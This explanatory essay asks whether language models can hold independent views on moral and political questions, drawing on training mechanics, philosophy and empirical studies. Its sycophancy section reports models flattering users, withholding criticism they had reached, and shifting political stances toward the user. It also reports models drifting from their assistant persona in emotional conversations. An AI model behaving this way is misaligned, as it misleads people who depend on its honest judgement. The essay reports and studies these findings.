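# Can a language model hold an independent view on human questions, or does it only recombine what people already think?

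## How a language model comes to have something to say

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on these models, which learn mainly from text that people wrote. When a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, or how much the rich owe the poor, the chatbot can answer fluently and give reasons. Some researchers and philosophers hold that such an answer can only rearrange or average opinions that people already had, while others think a model might reach a view that is its own in some useful sense. Much of the dispute depends on how developers train these systems, and the usual short description, "it predicts the next word", leaves out the most important details.

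### Pretraining and the spread of opinion

The first stage of training is pretraining. The model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article or a forum thread, and predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of a word). The training procedure compares the prediction with what the author wrote, then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the real token slightly more probable. It repeats this over a very large body of writing. A model that has gone through only this stage is called a base model (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*).

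Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to that essay, likens a base model to a very sophisticated autocomplete engine. The comparison is fair, but it makes predicting text sound easier than it is. As Marks and colleagues point out, continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires a grasp of long multiplication. Continuing a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants requires some representation of what each of them believes and desires. Likewise, a pacifist's essay continues differently from a general's, so a good predictor of moral argument has to track how each of them reasons as well as what each concludes.

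The prediction takes the form of a probability distribution, a list of possible continuations with a probability for each. Take a moral question that divides people: may someone break a promise to a friend who has since died, if keeping it would help nobody now alive? Suppose that in the training text "no" follows this question 55 per cent of the time, "yes" 30 per cent, and "only if the friend would have agreed" 15 per cent. (The figures are invented.)

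Pretraining scores a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next, so the penalty is large when that probability was very low. Suppose the training text contains three answers to a question, with "no" given 55 per cent of the time and the other two given 30 and 15 per cent of the time. A model that put 98 per cent on "no" and 1 per cent on each of the others would have an average penalty of about 2.08, using natural logarithms. A model that matched the actual split would have an average penalty of about 0.97, the lowest possible. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards the whole spread of views in its text, including those of minorities.

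This spread describes text rather than people, so someone who has written a thousand forum posts weighs more in it than someone who has written none. The probabilities also depend on everything that comes before the question, so the same question would have different continuations at the end of a sermon and a stand-up routine.

Real base models reproduce the spread of human opinion only roughly. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three base models, and the assistants that developers had made from them, on 59 economic questions from a Pew Research Center survey. They had each model answer in its own words, as an interview participant would, and compared its mix of answers with the mix among the real respondents. The base models came closer than the assistants in every comparison, but on average about a quarter of their answers would have had to move to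 a different option to match the human spread. By that measure, they did better than an even split across the four options in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On a measure that gives credit for near misses, they did better in 20 of 21. The models were small and the survey dated from 2019. Size may not be the obstacle, since larger base models produced more varied text than smaller ones in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026).

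### From a distribution to an answer

The system produces text by sampling. It draws a token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, computes a new distribution and draws again. If a user asks the model the promise question a hundred times, about 55 of the replies will be "no", about 30 "yes" and about 15 the conditional answer. Each reply gives one of the three views, chosen at random, rather than an average of them.

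A setting called temperature, written T, makes the lottery sharper or flatter. The system raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

For the promise question this gives the following chances, in per cent.

| Temperature | "No" | "Yes" | "Only if the friend would have agreed" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 44 | 33 | 23 |
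| 1 | 55 | 30 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 73 | 22 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 91 | 8 | 1 |
| approaching 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

(The table treats each answer as a single draw. In a longer reply temperature acts on every token in turn, and its effect on the whole is less tidy.)

The model is the same in every row. In the last row, the system picks the likeliest answer every time, so a user who saw only that row would conclude that the model holds the majority view without reservation, and would never see the 45 per cent of its distribution that lies on other answers. The complaint that language models can only repeat the majority is therefore true of this way of choosing a base model's answers, but not of what the model has learned. The modal answer, which is the one a model gives most often when asked the same question many times, is a real fact about the model but a poor summary of a distribution this divided.

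### Post-training and the assistant

Few people use a base model directly. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Later training, called post-training, turns it into an assistant with a consistent manner.

One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce example answers. It uses the same scoring rule as pretraining but different data. The pretraining text contained three different answers to the promise question, while a fine-tuning set may contain only one. In that case, the model scores best by giving that answer a probability of one.

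Developers also train models on people's ratings. People compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which they prefer, and training moves the assistant towards answers with a high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) gives the formula for the optimum: each answer's old probability is multiplied by e^(βr) and rescaled, where r is the reward and β grows as the penalty weakens. Suppose a model answers "no" 55 per cent of the time and gives one of two other answers the rest of the time. If "no" earns a reward 0.1 higher than the other two and β is 20, its share rises to 90 per cent, which is one way post-training can turn a slight majority into a strong default.

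Some post-training rewards the model for correct answers rather than for imitating text or matching human taste. In mathematics and programming, the model attempts many problems, and a verifier, such as a proof checker, reliably tells right answers from wrong ones. Training then strengthens whatever led to the correct results, even if the working is unlike anything a person has written.

Marks and colleagues describe the result as a character. On their account, pretraining teaches the model to simulate many personas, real and fictional, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, in whose voice the chatbot answers. Developers can get a crude version of the Assistant before any fine-tuning by giving a base model a transcript in which an assistant answers questions helpfully and letting it write the next reply. One early prompt of this sort contained fourteen sample conversations.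 Traces of the human personas remain after post-training. When asked why humans crave sugar, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the Assistant persona. Some kinds of ordinary conversation can make the model drift away from that persona.

If this account is right, a chatbot's opinion is roughly what the Assistant would be likely to say, and developers have a lot of influence over the Assistant's character. In its constitution for Claude, a document on how the model should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed on political topics by default and generally not to volunteer political opinions. A balanced reply from Claude about abortion may therefore reveal very little about which way the underlying distribution leans.

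It is unclear how complete this account is. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether a post-trained model also has goals or agency apart from the character it enacts. Anthropic adds that post-training grew substantially in scale during 2025, and that the account may fit models less well as their post-training becomes longer and more intensive.

### Questions without a checker

The promise question is a human question, meaning one about how to live, what matters or how society should be arranged, for which no agreed procedure checks the answer. In mathematics, anyone who doubts that 347 × 28 is 9,716 can redo the multiplication, and a proof checker can verify a much harder argument line by line. Even if every living mathematician believed a conjecture, checking a model's valid disproof would settle the matter in the model's favour. But if a model's answer about promises to the dead differs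 from the majority view, there is no check that both sides would accept.

Human questions may still have right answers, and many philosophers think they do. The definition requires only that people lack an agreed way to check. Many public disputes mix the two sorts of question. An argument about a carbon tax, for example, will usually involve both how far the tax would cut emissions, which is a matter for evidence, and how much people alive now owe to later generations, which is a human question.

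The lack of a checker also affects training, because the reward has to come from somebody's judgement or from a standard that somebody wrote down. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes training meant to make Claude flatter people less when they asked about their relationships. Claude wrote two responses to each of a set of invented situations, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the constitution, which people at Anthropic had written.

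### Mirror or participant

There are two opposed pictures of what such a system contributes when someone puts a human question to it.

In the first view, the model is a mirror or a library of human opinion. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather describes it as a mirror in Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines*. He says a model picks from a distribution of answers learned from digitised human writing, and post-training tends to narrow the plausible replies to one that is safe and helpful. His main examples are scientific topics such as climate change and vaccines, where experts largely agree. On the promise question, a mirror would have to reflect a particular person's view. The library comes from the psychologist Alison Gopnik and her co-authors, who group language models with writing, print and libraries as technologies that organise and pass on what people have found out. In their view,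 models are badly placed to discover things for themselves because they lack direct contact with the world. The political scientist Henry Farrell compares this position with three rivals in Programmable Mutter's *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* He places himself closest to Gopnik's camp, and allows that combining old templates in new ways could still be very useful.

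In the second picture, the model is a new participant in the discussion. It learned from other people's words, as human participants largely did, but it can weigh their arguments and may notice something they missed. Anthropic's constitution is closer to this picture. It describes ethics as "an open intellectual domain that we are mutually discovering" and expresses the hope that Claude's understanding of ethics will eventually exceed that of the people who made it. This hope is not evidence that a model can do so. The constitution also compares open questions in ethics to unresolved problems in mathematics. The comparison is weakest when we need to judge whether a model has found a new answer, because ethics lacks the proofs that mathematicians use to show each other that a solution is correct.

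If the model is a mirror, the spread of views in its training text and the developer's choices about which to favour fully explain its answer to the promise question. If it is a participant, it might find a fault in the reasoning behind "no" that nobody had pointed out, and some people who had answered "no" might change their minds after reading it.

Which picture is closer to the truth now matters to a great many people. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users. For *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed 1,505 American adults in May 2026, of whom 1,163 used language models. Of these users, 43 per cent had turned to chatbots for major decisions and 73 per cent said they followed the recommendations at least sometimes, although two-thirds also checked answers against other sources. When Anthropic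 sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, about 6 per cent came from people asking what they should do in their own lives. Three-quarters of these requests were about health, work, relationships or money. The researchers could not tell from the transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind.

Direct requests for political judgement are much rarer. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, but only about 0.01 per cent asked whom or what to vote for. If chatbots are shifting people's views on human questions, they probably do so mostly through advice about jobs, illnesses and marriages.

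## What an independent perspective would be

Someone who takes a marriage problem to a friend usually hopes the friend has a view that doesn't just repeat what other people say or what the asker wants to hear. Whether a language model could offer the same depends on what counts as having a view and what that view has to be independent of.

### Three conditions for a perspective

Here, a set of judgements counts as a perspective if it meets three conditions. The judgements stay the same when someone rewords the question without changing its substance. They are consistent with each other across related questions. They also rest on reasons, so a judgement changes if the reason for it fails.

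Suppose a model answers that nobody should break a promise to a dead friend, because the friend cared how things would turn out. It should give the same answer if the user writes "go back on my word" instead of "break a promise". It should not say a few questions later that relatives may ignore a dead man's funeral wishes because the dead have no interests. And if the user mentions that the friend lost all interest in the matter before he died, the model should at least become less sure, since otherwise its answer did not depend on the reason it gave.

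The definition leaves out consciousness, originality and truth. A consistent bigot has a perspective.

Models' moral judgments stay fairly consistent when the wording of a case changes slightly. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They made small edits, such as deleting a sentence or changing the weather, and had four models judge the results. The verdict changed in 7.5 per cent of cases, about as often as it changed when a model judged the same unedited post again. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five frontier models scored between 0.90 and 1.00 for consistency across paraphrases.

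Retelling the quarrel from another point of view had a larger effect, changing the verdict in 24.3 per cent of cases. This may be more than rewording, since a sensible person may trust someone's own account of a quarrel less than a neutral one. The effect of how the researchers set the task is harder to justify. Verdicts agreed only 67.6 per cent of the time when the researchers varied where the instructions appeared in the prompt or whether the explanation came before the verdict.

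Coherence across questions is weaker. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave five models pairs of short stories, each about a breach of a different moral principle, and asked which breach was worse. If a model weighs the principles against each other, its choices should fit a ranking. For example, a model that finds cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disobedience, should also find cruelty worse than disobedience.

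In 36 of 60 sets of choices, the model's more likely choice in every pair fitted a single ranking. If coin tosses settled all 21 pairs of the seven principles, a consistent ranking would come out about once in 400 sets. But the rankings were rarely firm. In just 8 of the 60 sets, the model chose the higher-ranked breach with at least 90 per cent probability in every pair. Swapping the order of the two stories changed the pattern in 26 of 30 comparisons.

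Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's choices over all its sets. For four of the five models, this produced a clear ranking, similar to the one most people give, but it matched none of the separate sets. Averaging can therefore produce a perspective that the model never showed in any single set. The experiment tested only snap judgements, because the models' step-by-step reasoning was switched off. People's moral choices also depend on order to some extent.

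The best evidence on the third condition comes from medicine. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) built 50 cases in which two recommendations were both medically reasonable but served different values, such as a patient's freedom and a patient's safety. Eleven of twelve models gave the same recommendation all ten times on at least half of the cases. A panel of 25 physicians was far more divided. In 24 cases, no more than 70 per cent of them chose the same option. Even so, the models' recommendations did respond to changes in the ethically relevant content.

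A judgement that rests on reasons should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models blamed the narrator more when the story included a line in which the narrator reports that most people thought the narrator had overreacted, although the line adds no fact about the quarrel itself. Together, these experiments suggest that models have something like a perspective on particular cases and much less of one on general principles.

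### Four kinds of independence

A view can depend on other people in several ways, and someone who denies that models have independent views may have any of them in mind.

A view is causally independent if its holder did not form it from other people's views. A second opinion is evidentially independent to the extent that it does not share the mistakes of the first. A view is independent of the asker if it does not change to suit whoever is asking. Independence of judgement is the ability to weigh the reasons for and against an inherited view and to reject it.

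Three human cases show how these can occur separately. Ruth grows up in a closed sect whose leader preaches that lying is the worst sin. She catches him lying and leaves. A scholar learns all her ethics within one religious tradition and stays in it. A juror cannot make sense of the evidence and votes "guilty" because the foreman did.

| | Causal | Evidential | From the asker | Of judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
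| Ruth | No | Partial, relative to those who stayed | Yes | Yes |
| The scholar | No | Low, relative to her colleagues | Usually | Depends on whether she could reject a teaching |
| The juror | No | None, relative to the foreman | Possibly | No |

The juror may repeat his verdict to anyone who asks, but firmness doesn't prove that he used his own judgement. The scholar is a harder case because her tradition taught her how to tell good arguments from bad. She still judges independently if she can decide that one of the tradition's famous arguments is bad and drop its conclusion. If she only ever finds new defences for what she already believed, she is more like the juror than she seems.

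Nobody in the table has causal independence. Even Ruth learned the rule she used to condemn the sect's leader from the sect itself. This is a problem for the common argument that language models have no independent views because they form their views from human writing, and a view formed from other people's views is not independent. By that standard, Ruth has no independent views either, and neither does anyone else who learned to speak and reason from other people. The argument therefore applies to people as much as to models, unless people have something else that models lack.

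The sceptic can reply that they do, because people have bodies, needs and experiences that did not come from text. Ruth might have gone hungry during the sect's fasts, or loved someone she was ordered to shun, and either experience could have counted against the teaching, whatever she had read. A model has only what people have written about such experiences.

This objection is better because it concerns whether anything outside other people's words can correct a view, not where the view started. A verifier can correct a model's views in mathematics, but human questions have no verifier.

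How much a model loses by this depends on how people change their minds. Some do so through argument alone. A person can give up meat after reading an essay, without ever visiting a farm. A model's training text also contains both the sect's sermons and its critics, which is more than Ruth had. The sceptic may answer that the essay only persuades readers who already know what pain is. That seems right, but a model that lacks one source of correction may still be able to use others, so whether it can judge independently has to be tested.

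### One perspective or many

In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) argued that a model contains many perspectives and that each prompt brings out one of them. They gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT a standard questionnaire on personal values, and placed before each question the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on a style of music, such as jazz or gospel. Nine of the ten values shifted significantly with the style of music. Laying the questions out as C++ code instead of a chat lowered the model's score for benevolence. If they are right, a model has no single view on a topic such as promises to the dead, and the discussion so far has been wrong to assume that it has one set of judgements to test.

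The ability to voice many views does not by itself show that a speaker has none, since a novelist can write a convincing murderer and still have opinions of their own. The comparison with a language model is imperfect, because Marks and colleagues describe the Assistant as itself one of the model's characters. A defender of models can accept this and say that the perspective belongs to the Assistant, while the underlying network has no single view. The question is then whether post-training keeps that character steady.

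Language models give stable answers to questions about values to some extent. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries about values to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Each model's answers varied around a centre. In three comparisons of a base model with its post-trained version, post-training had drawn the answers closer together and moved the centre. When prompts described social or economic pressure, scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed easily, while those for benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of all) hardly changed. These results need some caution because a centre is an average, and Wasson and colleagues showed how an average can hide a lack of order in the answers.

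Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, distinguished two kinds of steadiness. They had 15 models play 100 characters and answer a 30-item moral questionnaire ten times in each role. They first measured how little a model's answers varied within a role. The steadiest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored about 33 times higher than the least steady ones, and nearly all the differences between models were associated with which company made them. They also measured how far a model's answers moved from one role to another, and the most changeable model scored only 1.6 times higher than the least changeable. Costa and colleagues infer that post-training determines how consistently a model plays a role, while pretraining determines how readily it takes on a new one. If they are right, even a model that plays the Assistant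 very steadily can switch to another character when a prompt calls for one.

It can also give way without any such prompt. *The Assistant Axis* simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with three open models and tracked how close each stayed to its default persona. The models stayed near it when helping with coding or writing, but drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in how close the next reply was to the persona. The paper concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its persona.

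The reply to Kovač and colleagues therefore holds for short, neutral questions, which a current chatbot usually answers as the same character. It is weakest when a distressed person asks for advice, which is when a steady view might be most useful.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, is the clearest way a model can fail to be independent of the person asking. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of it in personal advice, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 models 11,587 prompts and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole in which the forum had decided the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with these writers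 51 per cent of the time.

Cheng and colleagues also measured the effect on users. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic version rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right, and about 10 per cent less willing to make amends, than those who used the other version. They also trusted the chatbot more.

A model with independent views would sometimes disagree with a crowd of Reddit users, and the comparison with the forum would count every such disagreement as flattery. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself. They showed seven models the same 200 posts twice, once as a story about an unnamed narrator and once as a message from the user. When a model had judged the narrator to be in the wrong,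 it often left that criticism out of its reply to the user. The share of criticisms withheld ranged from 27.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3 per cent for Llama 3.3. Shifts in the other direction were rare. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash about the user's emotional state raised its rate by a further 17 to 25 percentage points.

Part of this may be tact. The user hadn't asked for an assessment, and a kind friend might also hold back. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes substantive sycophancy, in which the judgement itself changes to suit the user, from social sycophancy, such as praise and reassurance, which can leave the judgement unchanged. The models that Li and colleagues tested could evidently reach the critical verdict, so they may have had a view and not expressed it. That possibility is somewhat reassuring about their independence of judgement, but it doesn't help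 a user who needed to hear the criticism.

On political questions, wording can change the stance itself. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models questions on ten disputed topics, varying only loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" versus "illegal immigrants". This reversed the model's stance in 16.9 per cent of matched pairs for open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, and in 4.2 per cent for closed ones. When the prompt described the user as liberal or conservative, the models' answers shifted towards that side.

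Newer models resist some kinds of pressure, but the resistance may be shallow. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing a job. When the user claimed to have already settled on an option, agreement that it was the better one rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. This is reasonable for a cat's name, because the owner's preference is a good reason to favour it. But a user who ends a question with "right?" reveals much the same preference, and many recent models then agree less often than when asked a neutral question. GPT-5.6-Luna's agreement fell by 28 points after "right?" and rose by 48 when the user claimed to have settled the matter. Parikh's results suggest that such models have learned to react to particular wording, since a model that discounted the user's preference itself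 would treat both messages alike.

A low rate of changed answers can mislead too. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that the rate depends both on how much the user sways the model and on how firm the answer was to begin with. In an invented example, two models favour "no" on the promise question, one at odds of 4 to 1 and the other at 19 to 1, and a hint from the user divides the odds by five in each. The first model now leans slightly towards "yes", while the second still favours "no" by nearly 4 to 1. The second looks independent, but the hint moved both by the same factor. Post-training tends to make answers firmer, so it can hide this kind of influence without reducing it.

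Some responsiveness to the user is also desirable, since people rightly change their minds when they hear new information. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that, on factual questions, models agreed more often with an apparently reliable source than with a user who contradicted it. This suggests that sycophancy is partly ordinary learning from context that gives too much weight to the user's unsupported claims. The fault is harder to correct on human questions, because people disagree about whose claims should outweigh the user's.

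Training a model to be more consistent does not stop it from siding with whoever is telling the story. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), 14.3 per cent of a model's moral verdicts flipped when the options were swapped, and reinforcement learning cut this to 6.6 per cent. The researchers also gave the model each person's account of the same quarrel. It sided with the person giving the account 45.3 per cent of the time before the training and 44.0 per cent after it.

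## The argument that a model can only recombine

People who doubt that a language model could have a view of its own often reason like this:

1. All of a model's content comes from text that people wrote.
2. Its output is a function of that content and the user's prompt.
3. Any such function only rearranges views that people already hold.
4. So the model has no view of its own.

A function here is any rule that turns inputs into an output. Premise 2 is nearly right. A model's output also depends on random sampling and its developers' choices, but random draws are not a source of insight, and the developers are people too. The argument is harder to answer than the complaint that models learned everything from others, which would mean Ruth has no independent views either. The argument depends on what a model does with the text, and people may be able to do something with their reading that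 a model can't.

### From Lovelace's engine to stochastic parrots

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. In Note G, which *Ada Lovelace* (2012) reprints, she wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* quotes more of the passage, in which Lovelace also expected that arranging formulae to suit the engine would throw many mathematical subjects "into new lights". She apparently thought recombination could teach people something, even if the machine contributed no ideas.

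Turing (1950) answered Ada Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He replied to the charge that a machine can "never do anything really new" by saying that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. He then turned to a version of the objection he thought better, that a machine can never surprise us, and said that machines often surprised him, largely because he calculated carelessly. *What got lost in translation when Alan Turing translated Ada Lovelace* (University of Birmingham) criticises him for replacing originality with surprise. The criticism is fair, since a throw of the dice can surprise someone without originating anything.

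Turing's explanation for the objection is more useful. He thought people expect no surprises from machines because they assume that a mind that learns a fact sees all its consequences at once. That assumption is false, and premise 3 is much less plausible without it.

Lovelace's version also fits language models poorly, because developers specify a training procedure and usually don't know what the model will answer about, say, promises to the dead until they ask it. Modern sceptics therefore argue that a model is limited by its training text rather than by its programmer's orders. The best-known phrase, "stochastic parrot", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. They wrote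 mainly about the costs of very large models, the biases in their training text and the readiness of readers to see meaning in fluent prose, rather than about originality. But their warning about "value-lock" bears directly on human questions. When a social movement changes how people talk about an issue, most of the existing text still uses the old terms, and a model trained on it may keep the old outlook in circulation.

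Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans gave the argument a different basis in a 2025 *Science* article that described large models as cultural and social technologies. Farrell explains in Programmable Mutter that Gopnik's side of the argument concerns the "inverse problem" of working out the structure of a new and changing world from the data it produces. Children solve it partly by trying things out, while a model has only a compressed record of what other people found. Farrell and Shalizi added a comparison with markets and bureaucracies, which also turn something too complex to grasp into a simpler form that people can use.

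The comparison with markets gives a reason to doubt premise 3. The price of wheat depends entirely on what buyers and sellers do, yet it may differ from every trader's opinion of what wheat is worth, and it can reflect a drought that most of them have not heard about. If a model is like a market, its output could depend wholly on human beliefs without being a belief that anyone holds.

### What "rearranges" has to mean

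Premise 3 is false if taken literally. A program could put "it is false that" in front of every sentence it receives. Given "cruelty to children is wrong", it would produce a view that hardly anyone has ever held. The view is terrible, but the premise covers every function, so one counterexample is enough to refute it.

The program did only rearrange ingredients that people supplied, as a sceptic will say, but it doesn't follow that a model can't hold an independent view. John Stuart Mill wrote *On Liberty* with inherited words and concepts, and much of his argument draws on earlier writers. If "rearranging" includes what Mill did, a model could rearrange human views and still have a view of its own. If it means restating what somebody already thinks, the little program is a counterexample to the claim that a program can only rearrange.

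The sceptic can repair the premise by dropping the claim about every function and saying that the functions training actually produces only restate existing views. This claim is much more reasonable, but it is empirical. It could be true of a 2020 model and false of a 2026 one, so it needs evidence about what particular systems do.

### What processing can add

A result from information theory seems to offer the sceptic a proof that works for any system. Let W be some fact about the world, X the text that people have written about it, and Y whatever a model produces from that text. The mutual information I(W;X), measured in bits, is the amount by which reading X reduces a reader's uncertainty about W. If Y depends on W only through X, then

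I(W;Y) ≤ I(W;X)

This is the data-processing inequality. In plain words, processing a text cannot add information about the world that the text did not contain.

Suppose we want to know whether a ship sank, and before any news arrives the chances are even, which is one bit of uncertainty. A witness who is right 90 per cent of the time supplies about 0.53 bits, and no retelling of the report can supply more. But suppose three such witnesses make their mistakes independently.

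| What a reader has | Chance that the best guess is right | Information about the ship |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One report | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| A retelling that reverses the report one time in ten | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| The majority verdict of three reports | 97.2% | 0.82 bits |
| All three reports | 97.2% | 0.86 bits |

As the inequality requires, the majority verdict contains less information than the three reports together, though only slightly less, because it doesn't show whether they were unanimous. It still contains more than any one witness had. The limit on a model's information is therefore the information in all of its training text combined, which nobody has read in full. In *Theory Is All You Need*, Felin and Holweg (2024) estimate that the latest models are trained on about 13 trillion words, which would take a person more than 164,000 years to read. Human writers copy one another's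 mistakes, so the gain from pooling what they write will be smaller than in the example, but the inequality does not rule out a gain.

The inequality also leaves out the work of drawing conclusions. The theorems of arithmetic follow from its axioms, so by this measure someone who knows the axioms has no uncertainty about any of those theorems. Even a proof that took seven years to find would add zero bits. Mutual information is therefore the wrong measure of what proofs contribute. Nobody has derived everything that follows from the axioms, and models have now proved theorems that people had failed to prove.

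The inequality also doesn't apply if the model can get the facts another way, such as from a proof checker's results during training, a web search, or the output of a program. A user who describes her marriage also gives the model facts that weren't in any training text.

How much this matters for human questions depends on what a good answer needs. Some answers depend on facts that nobody has written down, such as what a particular kind of grief is like for people who never write. A model that has only old text cannot recover those facts. Other answers depend on whether principles that people already accept are consistent with each other. Much of moral philosophy consists of working this out, which doesn't require new information.

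*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives a stronger impossibility result and then a way round it. It builds on a 2024 theory by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala about why models hallucinate, or state falsehoods fluently, and it counts any true statement missing from the training data as a discovery. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, no learning algorithm can make discoveries, because discoveries have almost no probability. The paper therefore adds a "frontier" of conjectures that the data make more likely than noise but do not settle. A model that generates conjectures from this frontier can make discoveries, though it will also produce falsehoods, and the paper bounds the ratio between the two. The impossibility result thus depends on assuming that the data hardly ever favour one unstated claim over another.

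### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

A well-known case from medicine shows that published data sometimes favour a claim nobody has stated. In Raynaud's syndrome, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. By the mid-1980s, some researchers had reported that patients' blood was often unusually viscous, that their platelets clumped easily and that their vessels constricted too readily. Others had reported that fish oil lowered the viscosity of blood, made platelets less likely to clump and affected how vessels constrict. The two groups barely cited each other. Don Swanson, an information scientist in Chicago, read both literatures and proposed in 1986 that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. He had found no author who had said so. In a small controlled trial in 1989, Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues found that fish oil helped patients with primary Raynaud's tolerate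 cold for longer, but not those whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease.

Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge". Every ingredient was already in print, so his hypothesis was a recombination if anything is. It was also new, and before 1986 it was apparently nobody's view. A claim can therefore be implied by human writing without being anyone's opinion. ("Implied" is a little generous here, since the papers made the link plausible and it took a trial to test it.)

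Swanson made the connection himself, but the method was mechanical enough for him to build software that searched for similar pairs of literatures. *LLM4SR* (2025), a survey of language models in scientific research, credits him with founding the field of literature-based discovery. It says that researchers long thought the method suited only a very narrow type of hypothesis, but that recent progress suggests it could be used more widely.

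Novelty is harder to establish for a language model. Swanson could search the medical indexes, but outsiders usually cannot search a model's training text. Mossel argues in *The Refutability Gap* that this is one reason reports of models deriving new science are not rigorous scientific claims. The objection applies equally to people who offer a model's striking opinion as proof of originality and to sceptics who insist the opinion must have been in the training text, because neither can check.

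Something similar could happen with a human question. Philosophers who write about promises generally accept that the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Lawyers who write about inheritance defend limits on how long the dead may control their property, partly because dead owners cannot change their minds when circumstances change. Together, these ideas suggest that a promise to a dead friend should weaken with time, since the friend can no longer release you from it. Somebody may well have argued this already, but the example shows that two separate literatures can point to a moral conclusion that neither contains.

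There is no clinical trial to test that conclusion, and the source material is also less consistent than in Swanson's case. Human writing about ethics constantly contradicts itself. In standard logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so a body of text that includes both the pacifist's principles and the general's implies every moral view. Showing that a view follows from what people have written therefore doesn't distinguish it from any other. Anyone who wants a particular conclusion has to decide which premises to keep, so recombination on human questions requires independent judgement. A model that kept whichever premises were most common would be deciding much as the juror did when he followed the foreman.

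### Libraries and librarians

Premise 1, that all of a model's content comes from human text, faces a separate difficulty. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, start from "bibliotechnism", their name for the view that models are cultural technologies and not agents. They first ask how such a technology could produce meaningful sentences that nobody had written.

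Lederman and Mahowald answer with the example of a photocopied biography. The word "Shakespeare" on the copy refers to the poet because the biographer's original word did, and it would still do so if the page had blown into a faulty copier by accident. They call this derivative meaning. A program that picked words at random would also produce words with derivative meaning, but a sentence it produced by luck would mean no more than marks left by the wind in sand. Language models differ from such a program because they are sensitive to whether their training text makes sense, and a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish. Their new sentences can therefore inherit both the meanings of the individual words and whatever combines those words into a meaningful sentence.

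This defence of the library view counts against premise 3. One of its examples is a simple program that swaps names in sentences and produces "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The sentence is false, but it would still have a meaning even if no one had ever considered the idea. On this account, a library could contain a claim that none of its authors made.

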